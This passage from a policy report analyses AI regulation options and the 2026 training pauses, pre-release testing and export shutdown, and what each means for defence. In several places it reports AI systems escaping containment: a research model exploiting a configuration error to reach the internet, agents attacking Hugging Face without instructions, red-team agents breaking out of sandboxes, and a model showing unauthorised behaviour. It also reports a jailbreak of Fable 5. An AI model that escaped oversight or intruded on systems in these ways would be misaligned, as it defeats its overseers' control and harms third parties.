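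Their complaint has plausible reasons behind it. Large customers may demand the same safety documents from suppliers of every size, and a frontier developer may use contracts to pass its own legal duties on to start-ups that use its models. Investors may also account for the compliance costs a company would face if it outgrew the exemption. Even so, these costs are smaller than the full cost of compliance, so an exemption still helps.

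The exemption doesn't help mid-sized companies that have enough revenue to fall under the rule but much less money than OpenAI. These companies are the most likely to challenge the leaders, so this is the strongest form of the argument that regulation entrenches the leaders. Legislators could reduce the problem by having the government pay for the tests, or by making the duties grow with company size. Raising the revenue threshold would be a worse solution, because a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could then build a dangerous model outside the law.

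Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models rather than training frontier models themselves. A frontier rule would affect them by delaying those models or raising their prices, not by adding paperwork, so competition among the model makers matters more to them than any exemption. Whatever Amodei's motives, a rule that costs the leaders a great deal and small firms very little would be an odd way to protect Anthropic.

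### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each interrupted their own work this year, which gives some evidence of what stopping costs.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | For two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models for release; for longer, its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September |
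| OpenAI, September | For 11 days, reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Products already on sale | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model until January; general release of new frontier models | Smaller experiments and sales of existing models | "Costly delays", with no figure |

OpenAI announced the August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. It paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* described this as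 pausing "much of its model development", which is broader than OpenAI's own account. The company also stopped running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet, and many of those jobs were still waiting when it made the announcement.

OpenAI admitted to significant costs and delays in its research but did not quantify them. Its customers noticed little. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI released Astra just 16 days after the announcement. Astra might have come out sooner without the pause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

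OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then set teams of AI agents to break out of its closed environments, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes it as saying that they escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before training resumed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli has since released corrected versions, so the pause brought some benefit to civilians outside OpenAI.

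The pause has ended, but OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and has built an offline copy of web material for them to practise on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It will keep this up until better safeguards justify more access, but doesn't say what those would be. OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It did so because its researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour, so the lost sales were due more to the model's faults than to the pause.

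No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Staff therefore kept working, but on different things. General release of new frontier models is also on hold, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months. Tech Trenches dates the latest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

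Anthropic's share price is a poor measure of the cost. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. The stock had already gained roughly 11% the Friday before, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Investors also partly knew about the delay. Anthropic's October filing had told them that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. The stock's earlier swings were also large enough to hide the effect of a six-week delay. The company's value fell from $2 trillion on its first day to about $1.3 trillion within two weeks, and the stock dipped below its offer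 price before recovering, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a harsher hypothetical pause, in which the company stops deploying a model and training its successor while rivals carry on. Its guess is that this might cost $2 billion a day in market value. Nothing this year has tested that guess, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

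The longest delay to a product probably cost more than any of the training pauses. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the decision not to release Mythos between February and June had probably cost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. Anthropic's revenue still reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers that growth slow by the company's standards, but he blames weaker models, customers' worries about data retention and strong competition from Astra.

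### Why a legal pause would cost more

A company that pauses voluntarily chooses what to stop, when to stop and when to restart. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work that customers would not miss for months. They chose halts they could absorb, so a legal pause would be at least as disruptive. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company won't limit the pace of frontier development alone, beyond admitting outside evaluators.

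The effects of a pause also depend on its length. A company can give its engineers security work for six weeks, but some would leave during a year-long halt. The company would also still have to pay for computing power. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy it at roughly $800 billion, and Anthropic signed those contracts expecting to train and sell new models. A long pause could leave it unable to pay, which would also hurt the chip makers and data-centre builders it contracted with.

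A legal pause would be easier on AI companies in one respect, because it would stop their competitors too. When OpenAI slows down alone, its customers can go to a competitor, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. The public would lose more under a legal pause, though, because no competitor could supply the missing product. Share prices and market shares are therefore poor measures of the public's loss. A legal pause might do little to Anthropic's position against OpenAI and still deprive hospitals of a better model for a year.

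### When the loss reaches the military

Lost civilian innovation affects defence most directly through delay, since the Pentagon buys the same frontier models as everyone else. It can also reduce the money available for research. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon equals about 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Civilian customers pay for nearly all of the research, so if a rule cut their spending by even a few per cent, contracts of that size could not make up the difference, and the company would have to raise more from investors or train smaller models.

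Barriers to new firms affect defence more slowly, through the market route that Cheverton described. A rule that heavily burdened second-tier laboratories could harm defence in this way even if it delayed no models.

Much civilian innovation, however, has no military customer. If an AI version of the GDPR drove thousands of shopping and photo apps out of the market, consumers would lose something, but the armed forces would be almost unaffected unless a team that might later have worked on defence gave up. The same is true of the AI Act's duties for hiring software. Losing new civilian products also does the military little harm where it is far behind what is already on sale, as it is with office software.

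A waiver could let the armed forces use a finished model before its general release. Anthropic, for example, is holding back general release of its newest models, and a government could in principle still let vetted military users have a model in the same position.

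## Which rules are proposed instead of a pause, and how would each affect defence?

A government can regulate AI without a pause, for example by letting the armed forces use a model before the public can. Its many other options range from leaving companies to check themselves to letting officials stop a training run, which for the company concerned would be almost the same as a pause.

| Rule | When it applies | Who acts | What they can stop |
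|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Once a company has signed | The company, its auditor and a committee of its board | Nothing by law |
| Liability | After someone suffers harm | Victims, prosecutors and courts | Usually nothing in advance |
| Security standards for model weights | While a company develops frontier models | The company, reporting to an agency | Nothing, unless the law adds penalties |
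| Executive Order 14409 | When a model's hacking ability is high enough | The National Security Agency, if the company cooperates | Nothing |
| State disclosure laws | When a developer is large enough | State officials | Nothing, but they can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | When a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | The European Commission | Sales in the EU |
| Amodei's tests | At training, internal use and release | Government or licensed testers | All three |
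| Amodei's waiting period | When a new model is significantly more capable | The company, though an agency could extend the wait | Use of that model to improve later ones |
| Amodei's checkpoints | When capabilities outrun safeguards | The government | Training and release |

Amodei's three rules and the security standards are only proposals. Courts can already hold AI companies liable, though less strictly than Karp would like.

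### Promises in the White House accord

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company makes four promises:

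1. It will monitor its models during training and after release, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator will make an independent assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

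As Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, none of this adds a regulatory requirement. The administration did not want one. On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The armed forces lose nothing under the accord, because no company has to wait for anyone's approval. They might gain something, because the first promise covers the kind of intrusion that OpenAI's agents committed in July and applies both before and after release. But a Pentagon buyer could not use the accord to compare suppliers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can hire its own auditor and agree with it on what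 to measure.

Amodei signed the accord and welcomed it, but he also warned that "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk, which is the main reason for wanting more. Supporters can answer that voluntary rules may become law later. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps", and even Zuckerberg, who thinks the government doesn't need to intervene, called the commitments a significant positive step. A company that broke its public promise might also have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against firms that deceive their customers. That threat only works if outsiders learn of the breach, and they would have to rely on auditors whom the companies choose and pay.

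### Liability for companies and executives

Under Karp's proposal, nobody would have to approve a model in advance. Victims could sue the company after something went wrong, and prosecutors could charge its executives.

Civil liability largely exists already, because people can sue a company that harms them by failing to take reasonable care. Criminal law fits less well. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. But the main American hacking statute punishes deliberate intrusion, so prosecutors could use it much more easily against a criminal who directs an agent to attack a bank than against OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions. Prosecuting executives in a case like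 OpenAI's would probably require Congress to create a new offence, such as recklessly ignoring a known danger.

Making suppliers pay for their failures encourages careful testing, which helps the armed forces, but it also discourages dangerous work, including much military work. American law already reduces this problem for weapons makers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from lawsuits over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of the dangers it knew about. A commercial model such as ChatGPT would probably fail the first condition, because the government did not specify how to build it. Congress could extend the protection to AI suppliers, but that would weaken the incentive Karp wants to create.

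The main objection to liability is that some damage would be too large for a company to pay for. Amodei thinks an internet-wide botnet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, several times the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its listing. Once the damages exceed everything a company has, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. Prison, the other half of Karp's proposal, would still frighten executives whose company was already bankrupt. Amodei wants liability as well as regulation. In a passage thezvi quotes and agrees with, he says companies should be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits.

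### Security standards for model weights

Security standards would serve defence most directly, since they are meant to stop a rival from closing the American lead through theft. In June Anthropic proposed that frontier developers secure their whole development environment against external and internal threats. Each developer would publish an outline of its security programme, share the details with a government agency on request and test its security regularly. Developers would also have a way to report distillation attacks to the agency.

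Trump's June executive order made it national policy to protect American technology from theft by adversaries, but it set no security standard for developers. The 2026 defence act covers only the Pentagon's suppliers, so a laboratory with no military contracts could have a model as good as the Pentagon's but weak security.

The armed forces would lose little from a security standard for model weights. A company would spend money on security staff, and its researchers would work more slowly because fewer of them could handle the weights. Security work can delay a model, as it has at Anthropic, but it need not if developers meet the standard as they go along.

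Perhaps no company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, but a standard can still help by delaying theft. Suppose Chinese spies need six months to steal a model that they could otherwise have taken on the day it was finished. The stolen model would then be six months old, and the best Chinese models are already only about seven months behind, so the theft would gain China about a month.

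### Pre-release testing under Executive Order 14409

The government was testing models before Trump's order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 May NIST announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down, CIO Dive reported. The White House had mostly opposed safety rules, but changed course after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

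Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a system that works like this:

1. Officials use a classified set of tests to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that collects electronic intelligence, sets the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must consult several other officials, including the national cyber director.
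3. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access to it "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can get the model early.

In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which could be weeks ahead of its public release. News reports usually described them as time before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that gave the government a week would still be within the framework. Nothing obliges a company to stop, although eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* calls the period a "30-day pause". The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

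An earlier outline of the order, seen by the news site Nextgov/FCW, would have given the government 90 days to assess models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order two weeks before he did, but postponed it because the industry was worried about overregulation. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports weeks of conflict inside the White House and says the 90 days of testing would have been mandatory. Washington Technology mentions only the longer period. According to eWeek, the cut to 30 days helped persuade Trump to sign.

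If AI's cyber abilities double about every five months, they advance by about three-fifths of a doubling in 90 days and about one-fifth in 30 days. The shorter period gives testers less time to find problems and defenders less time to repair their systems. It also gives everyone else the model sooner, including Chinese laboratories that learn from American releases. These periods are separate from the 14 days or the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's November plan, which concern how soon a company may use a new model to build better ones.

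The military gains more from this order than other users do. The NSA can see how well a new model attacks computer systems before most people have it, and the Pentagon can use the time to repair its own networks. Pentagon staff are also the least likely to have to wait for a model, because their own department does the testing. The delay mainly affects civilian customers, who might get a model up to 30 days later.

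The weakness is that a company with a dangerous model can decline. The Congressional Research Service similarly criticised the NIST agreements for not including every frontier developer and not providing for public reporting of results. Companies do have reasons to cooperate, since the government is a large customer and helps choose who gets early access. Classifying the results is also reasonable, because attackers could use published results to choose a model. But the order covers only cyber abilities, so the NSA could not designate a model that was dangerous only because it helped people make biological weapons.

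Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, quoted by CIO Dive, objected to the Treasury's leading role. The order puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, though neither AI nor cybersecurity is among the department's main areas of expertise. The criticism is fair for the clearinghouse, but the NSA, which has expertise in both, decides which models count as covered.

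### State reports and European recalls

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are disclosure laws. In the essay Anthropic published in June, Amodei wrote that he had wanted such laws to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report critical safety incidents. He chose disclosure because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have added paperwork and missed the real risks. He hoped the resulting evidence would later help legislators write "smart legislation" aimed at the worst dangers.

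Defence loses almost nothing from reporting rules, because they don't delay any model. California's SB 53 also lets companies leave out details that could harm national security. But defence also gains little. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

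thezvi supports risk reports and independent audits of them, but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and concludes that a company can submit one thing for the law and keep another "for real". The obvious remedy is to have someone inside the company compare the reports with what the staff do, which is one purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators.

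Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market.

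European defence ministries could benefit from the security duty, which American federal law lacks. But the Commission could take a commercial model off the market while their staff were using it, because the military exemption fully protects only versions made exclusively for the armed forces. The Commission is a civilian regulator and might not give much weight to a ministry's needs. A recall would affect American forces only if the company withdrew the model everywhere.

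### Amodei's tests and embedded evaluators

In June Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before airlines can fly them, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release. By November he wanted it to be able to stop internal training and use as well, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei calls his plan an early outline of legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes five principles:

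1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human involvement.
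5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The tests in the second principle would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national-security dangers, which is far more than the NSA measures. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, training or internal use. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to keep these decisions from being arbitrary or secret.

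The armed forces would get models that testers had examined for more than hacking ability, and how soon they got them would depend on how fast the testers worked. A waiver could give the Pentagon a model whose public release was blocked, but not one whose training was blocked. The testers might belong to an existing department or to a new agency, such as the one Rasser (2026) proposes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Either way, the law would have to set a deadline for their decisions, because testing without one could become a de facto pause.

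Amodei modelled the embedded evaluators on the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models. He gives METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as an example. The evaluators could not stop anything themselves, but the other rules depend on facts they would be in the best position to check, including whether a company had observed a waiting period.

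For defence, the main worry is spying. Each evaluator with an employee's access is one more person a foreign intelligence service could recruit, and some of the company's work may be classified. Frontier companies already give many employees that access, so a few carefully vetted evaluators would add little to the risk. Anthropic has started working with evaluators, but thezvi attributes the limits on their access partly to the companies' need to protect intellectual property. Congress could help protect it by making AI evaluators subject to the criminal penalty that American bank examiners face for disclosing certain confidential information without permission.

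### The waiting period

Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. He compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*). According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei thinks today's models can't build a successor without people but may be able to in the near future. A few weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

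Anthropic's wait is 14 days, and safety research is exempt. Constantin reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may get longer. Waiting less than 60 to 90 days makes commercial sense. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, whereas a law would make its rivals wait too.

The wait would not stop research, because staff could carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work s times as fast as the old one. During a wait of w days, they do work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so:

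delay = w(1 − 1/s)

| How much faster the new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

If American companies built three such models a year, one after another, and each made research 1.5 times as fast, 90-day waits would set them back by about three months a year. That is a large part of a seven-month lead if China does not slow at all. But models that speed up American research would probably also widen the lead, so the true loss would be smaller. Under the same assumptions, 60-day waits would set the companies back by about two months a year, and Anthropic's 14-day waits by about two weeks.

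The rule limits how a developer uses its finished model in research but doesn't stop sales, so the armed forces would not have to wait for that model. The loss to defence would be a delay of a few weeks in getting the next one. In return, people would have time to study each model before it influenced the next. Without that time, a fault could pass through several generations of models and into the systems the Pentagon buys.

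Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the wait is too short. In *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, a report by the left-leaning news site Common Dreams, he says the industry could still get "dangerously close to the line" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating sharply. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a 90-day wait would still allow each new model to help build the next about four times a year, and a 60-day wait about six times. But the delay is longer for models that speed up research more, so the limit is strictest when progress is most dangerous.

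A bigger problem is deciding which models and which work the wait covers. A company could improve a model in small steps, with no version "significantly" more capable than the last. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and the same software might help with both safety research and the next training run. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this, but the law would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily get round.

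### Capability checkpoints

The fifth principle is the strictest rule. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could block training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. For example, once a model can break into a well-protected network by itself, a law might require its maker to show that it can detect and stop rogue agents before training a stronger model.

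A checkpoint would keep the armed forces from relying on systems that nobody could control. Its harm to defence would depend on how many companies failed. If only one did, the Pentagon could buy from another, as it did after the dispute over Claude. If none could meet the standard, American progress would stop while China's continued, as in a pause. To address this, Amodei proposes tightening the controls on China at the same time, which would give American companies more time to pass.

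The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests a milder version in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. The paper proposes setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed one would get incentives to move staff and money from the riskiest research to making automation safer, or to helping people use existing AI. Defence would probably benefit from the second option, since many Pentagon staff still lack good software for using current models.

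Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they accept only preparations that would be worth making even if the danger turned out to be small. They also reject rules that put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, or that create a regulator others could easily misuse. Amodei's checkpoints might create such a regulator, depending on who ran them.

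*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when companies in a given country develop AI above a specified level of capability. The AI Futures Project's earlier plan put international agreement before serious domestic rules, but it now says starting with domestic rules may be good. A fixed date is easier for companies to plan around than a checkpoint, but they would have to wait for the date even if their safeguards were ready early.

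### A brake or a rubber stamp?

Those who think Amodei's rules go too far mostly distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep others out. The conservative site The Patriot Post likewise asks who would benefit most in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026).

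Amodei's answer to the question about officials is not good enough. His administrative process would let companies challenge a decision, but in the Anthropic case the appeals court gave the government the benefit of the doubt because national security was at stake. A future administration that disliked a company could cite security to block its model. A law could reduce this danger by requiring written reasons, a short deadline and a judge who can see the classified evidence. These protections would also help the Pentagon, which might otherwise lose a supplier for political reasons.

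Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project are among the critics who think the rules are too weak. Common Dreams reports their argument that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model might pose, so judging models one by one will fail. They fear that companies would continue as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Testing may well miss dangers, as it does with medicines, but a pause has the same problem, because the department that Sanders and Casar want would also have to know which models were safe.

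Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support it in practice. He says Anthropic has promoted just one federal bill, which would have let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent danger of catastrophe. Amodei has promised to make legislation one of his priorities. Bullock suggests that legislators write the strong bill the essay describes and ask whether Anthropic supports it. That would be a simple test, though even a sincere company might object to how a particular bill was written.

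### The task force and the new Congress

The Super Intelligence Force is due to report around 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring expects it to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. Trump also ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days of 29 September, Business Standard reports. He wants government documents to use the term for AI in general, whereas Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence. This could cause confusion, so any law will need its own precise definition.

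A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, says that AI will be a top priority when Democrats take control of the Senate in January and that they are working on comprehensive legislation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that she expects them to focus on national security risks and on AI that can break into banks and governments. She also thinks some Republicans may cooperate now that they have seen the consequences of inaction.

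Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto anything they pass. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in both chambers, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes just to reach the president. So a law with all five of Amodei's principles is unlikely before 2029 unless many Republicans change their minds.

Narrower rules have a better chance of passing than a pause, especially in the annual defence act, which members of both parties want to pass. When Trump vetoed that act in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days. Security standards for model weights would fit into it because they protect the military's lead. Tests with power to block a release would be harder to include, since opponents would say they threaten that lead.

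## What did the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models show?

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order under export-control law led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide for 18 days. This happened even though Congress has not given any agency the power to block a frontier model and the president opposes slowing AI down.

### From the security finding to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in its Glasswing programme, for defensive cybersecurity.

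Within three days, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown.

The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version, in which David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) doesn't mention such a request. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the order, which arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, contained no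 details of the security concern.

The order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", whether abroad or in the United States. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that this included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

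*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that Anthropic had no choice but to switch everything off. People can open accounts with little more than an email address and disguise their location, and a block on foreign internet addresses would not have covered a foreign engineer in San Francisco. The shutdown was therefore wider than the order that caused it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

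The main factual dispute is how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the White House worried about China's access. Anthropic called the finding minor and said it had reproduced the results with eight other models, including an older, smaller one of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 did not deny China any capability it lacked.

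But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they covered only what the Amazon report had demonstrated. A cautious official could still have worried that someone would take the method further. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it had grounds for that worry.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, when he let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. After reviewing the security concerns, his department lifted the rest on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found both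 the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think that about the old safeguards, a worldwide shutdown was hard to justify, but this is Anthropic's summary of their view.

### What defence users lost

What happened to American military and intelligence users during the 18 days is not public. Anthropic said it had suspended the models for "all users", which would seem to include them, but it did not mention the armed forces in either of its statements. Reddie, citing the news site Semafor, describes the trusted partners of 26 June as major American companies and government agencies, so some agencies had probably been without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

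The armed forces probably lost little from the shutdown. The two models were three days old, so the Pentagon could hardly have built them into its systems, and Hegseth had already ordered his department to stop using Anthropic's products. The shutdown did not affect older Claude models, which the Pentagon was still using.

Cyber defenders had more to lose, because Mythos 5 was meant for them. American organisations in the Glasswing programme lost access to it for two weeks, though they could presumably have gone back to April's Mythos Preview, since the order named only the two new models. Foreign partners waited longer. Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June, and it reported a day later that access to both models was restored. It is also not public whether these partners included any allied military or intelligence service. The order's wording would also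 have covered Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

The shutdown is very weak evidence of how a pause in training would affect the American lead. Anthropic could keep training its next model, although its foreign researchers could not legally use the two newest ones in their work. Even if the whole company had stopped for 18 days, the delay would have been less than a tenth of a seven-month lead, and its American rivals did not stop.

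Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, is more worried about customers. He argues that Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good, so each unpredictable interruption gives companies and governments abroad a reason to switch to them. He also thinks allies increasingly see American export decisions as a weapon. These effects could harm defence over several years, but he doesn't give figures for customers who left, and 18 days is a short time to look for such losses.

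### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of dual-use technology. Under the department's regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. A Californian company that shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in its own office may need the same licence as if it had sent them to China. The rule doesn't apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

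The department can also impose such a requirement quickly, without public consultation, by informing a single company in a private letter that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one to cut off every foreigner in the world.

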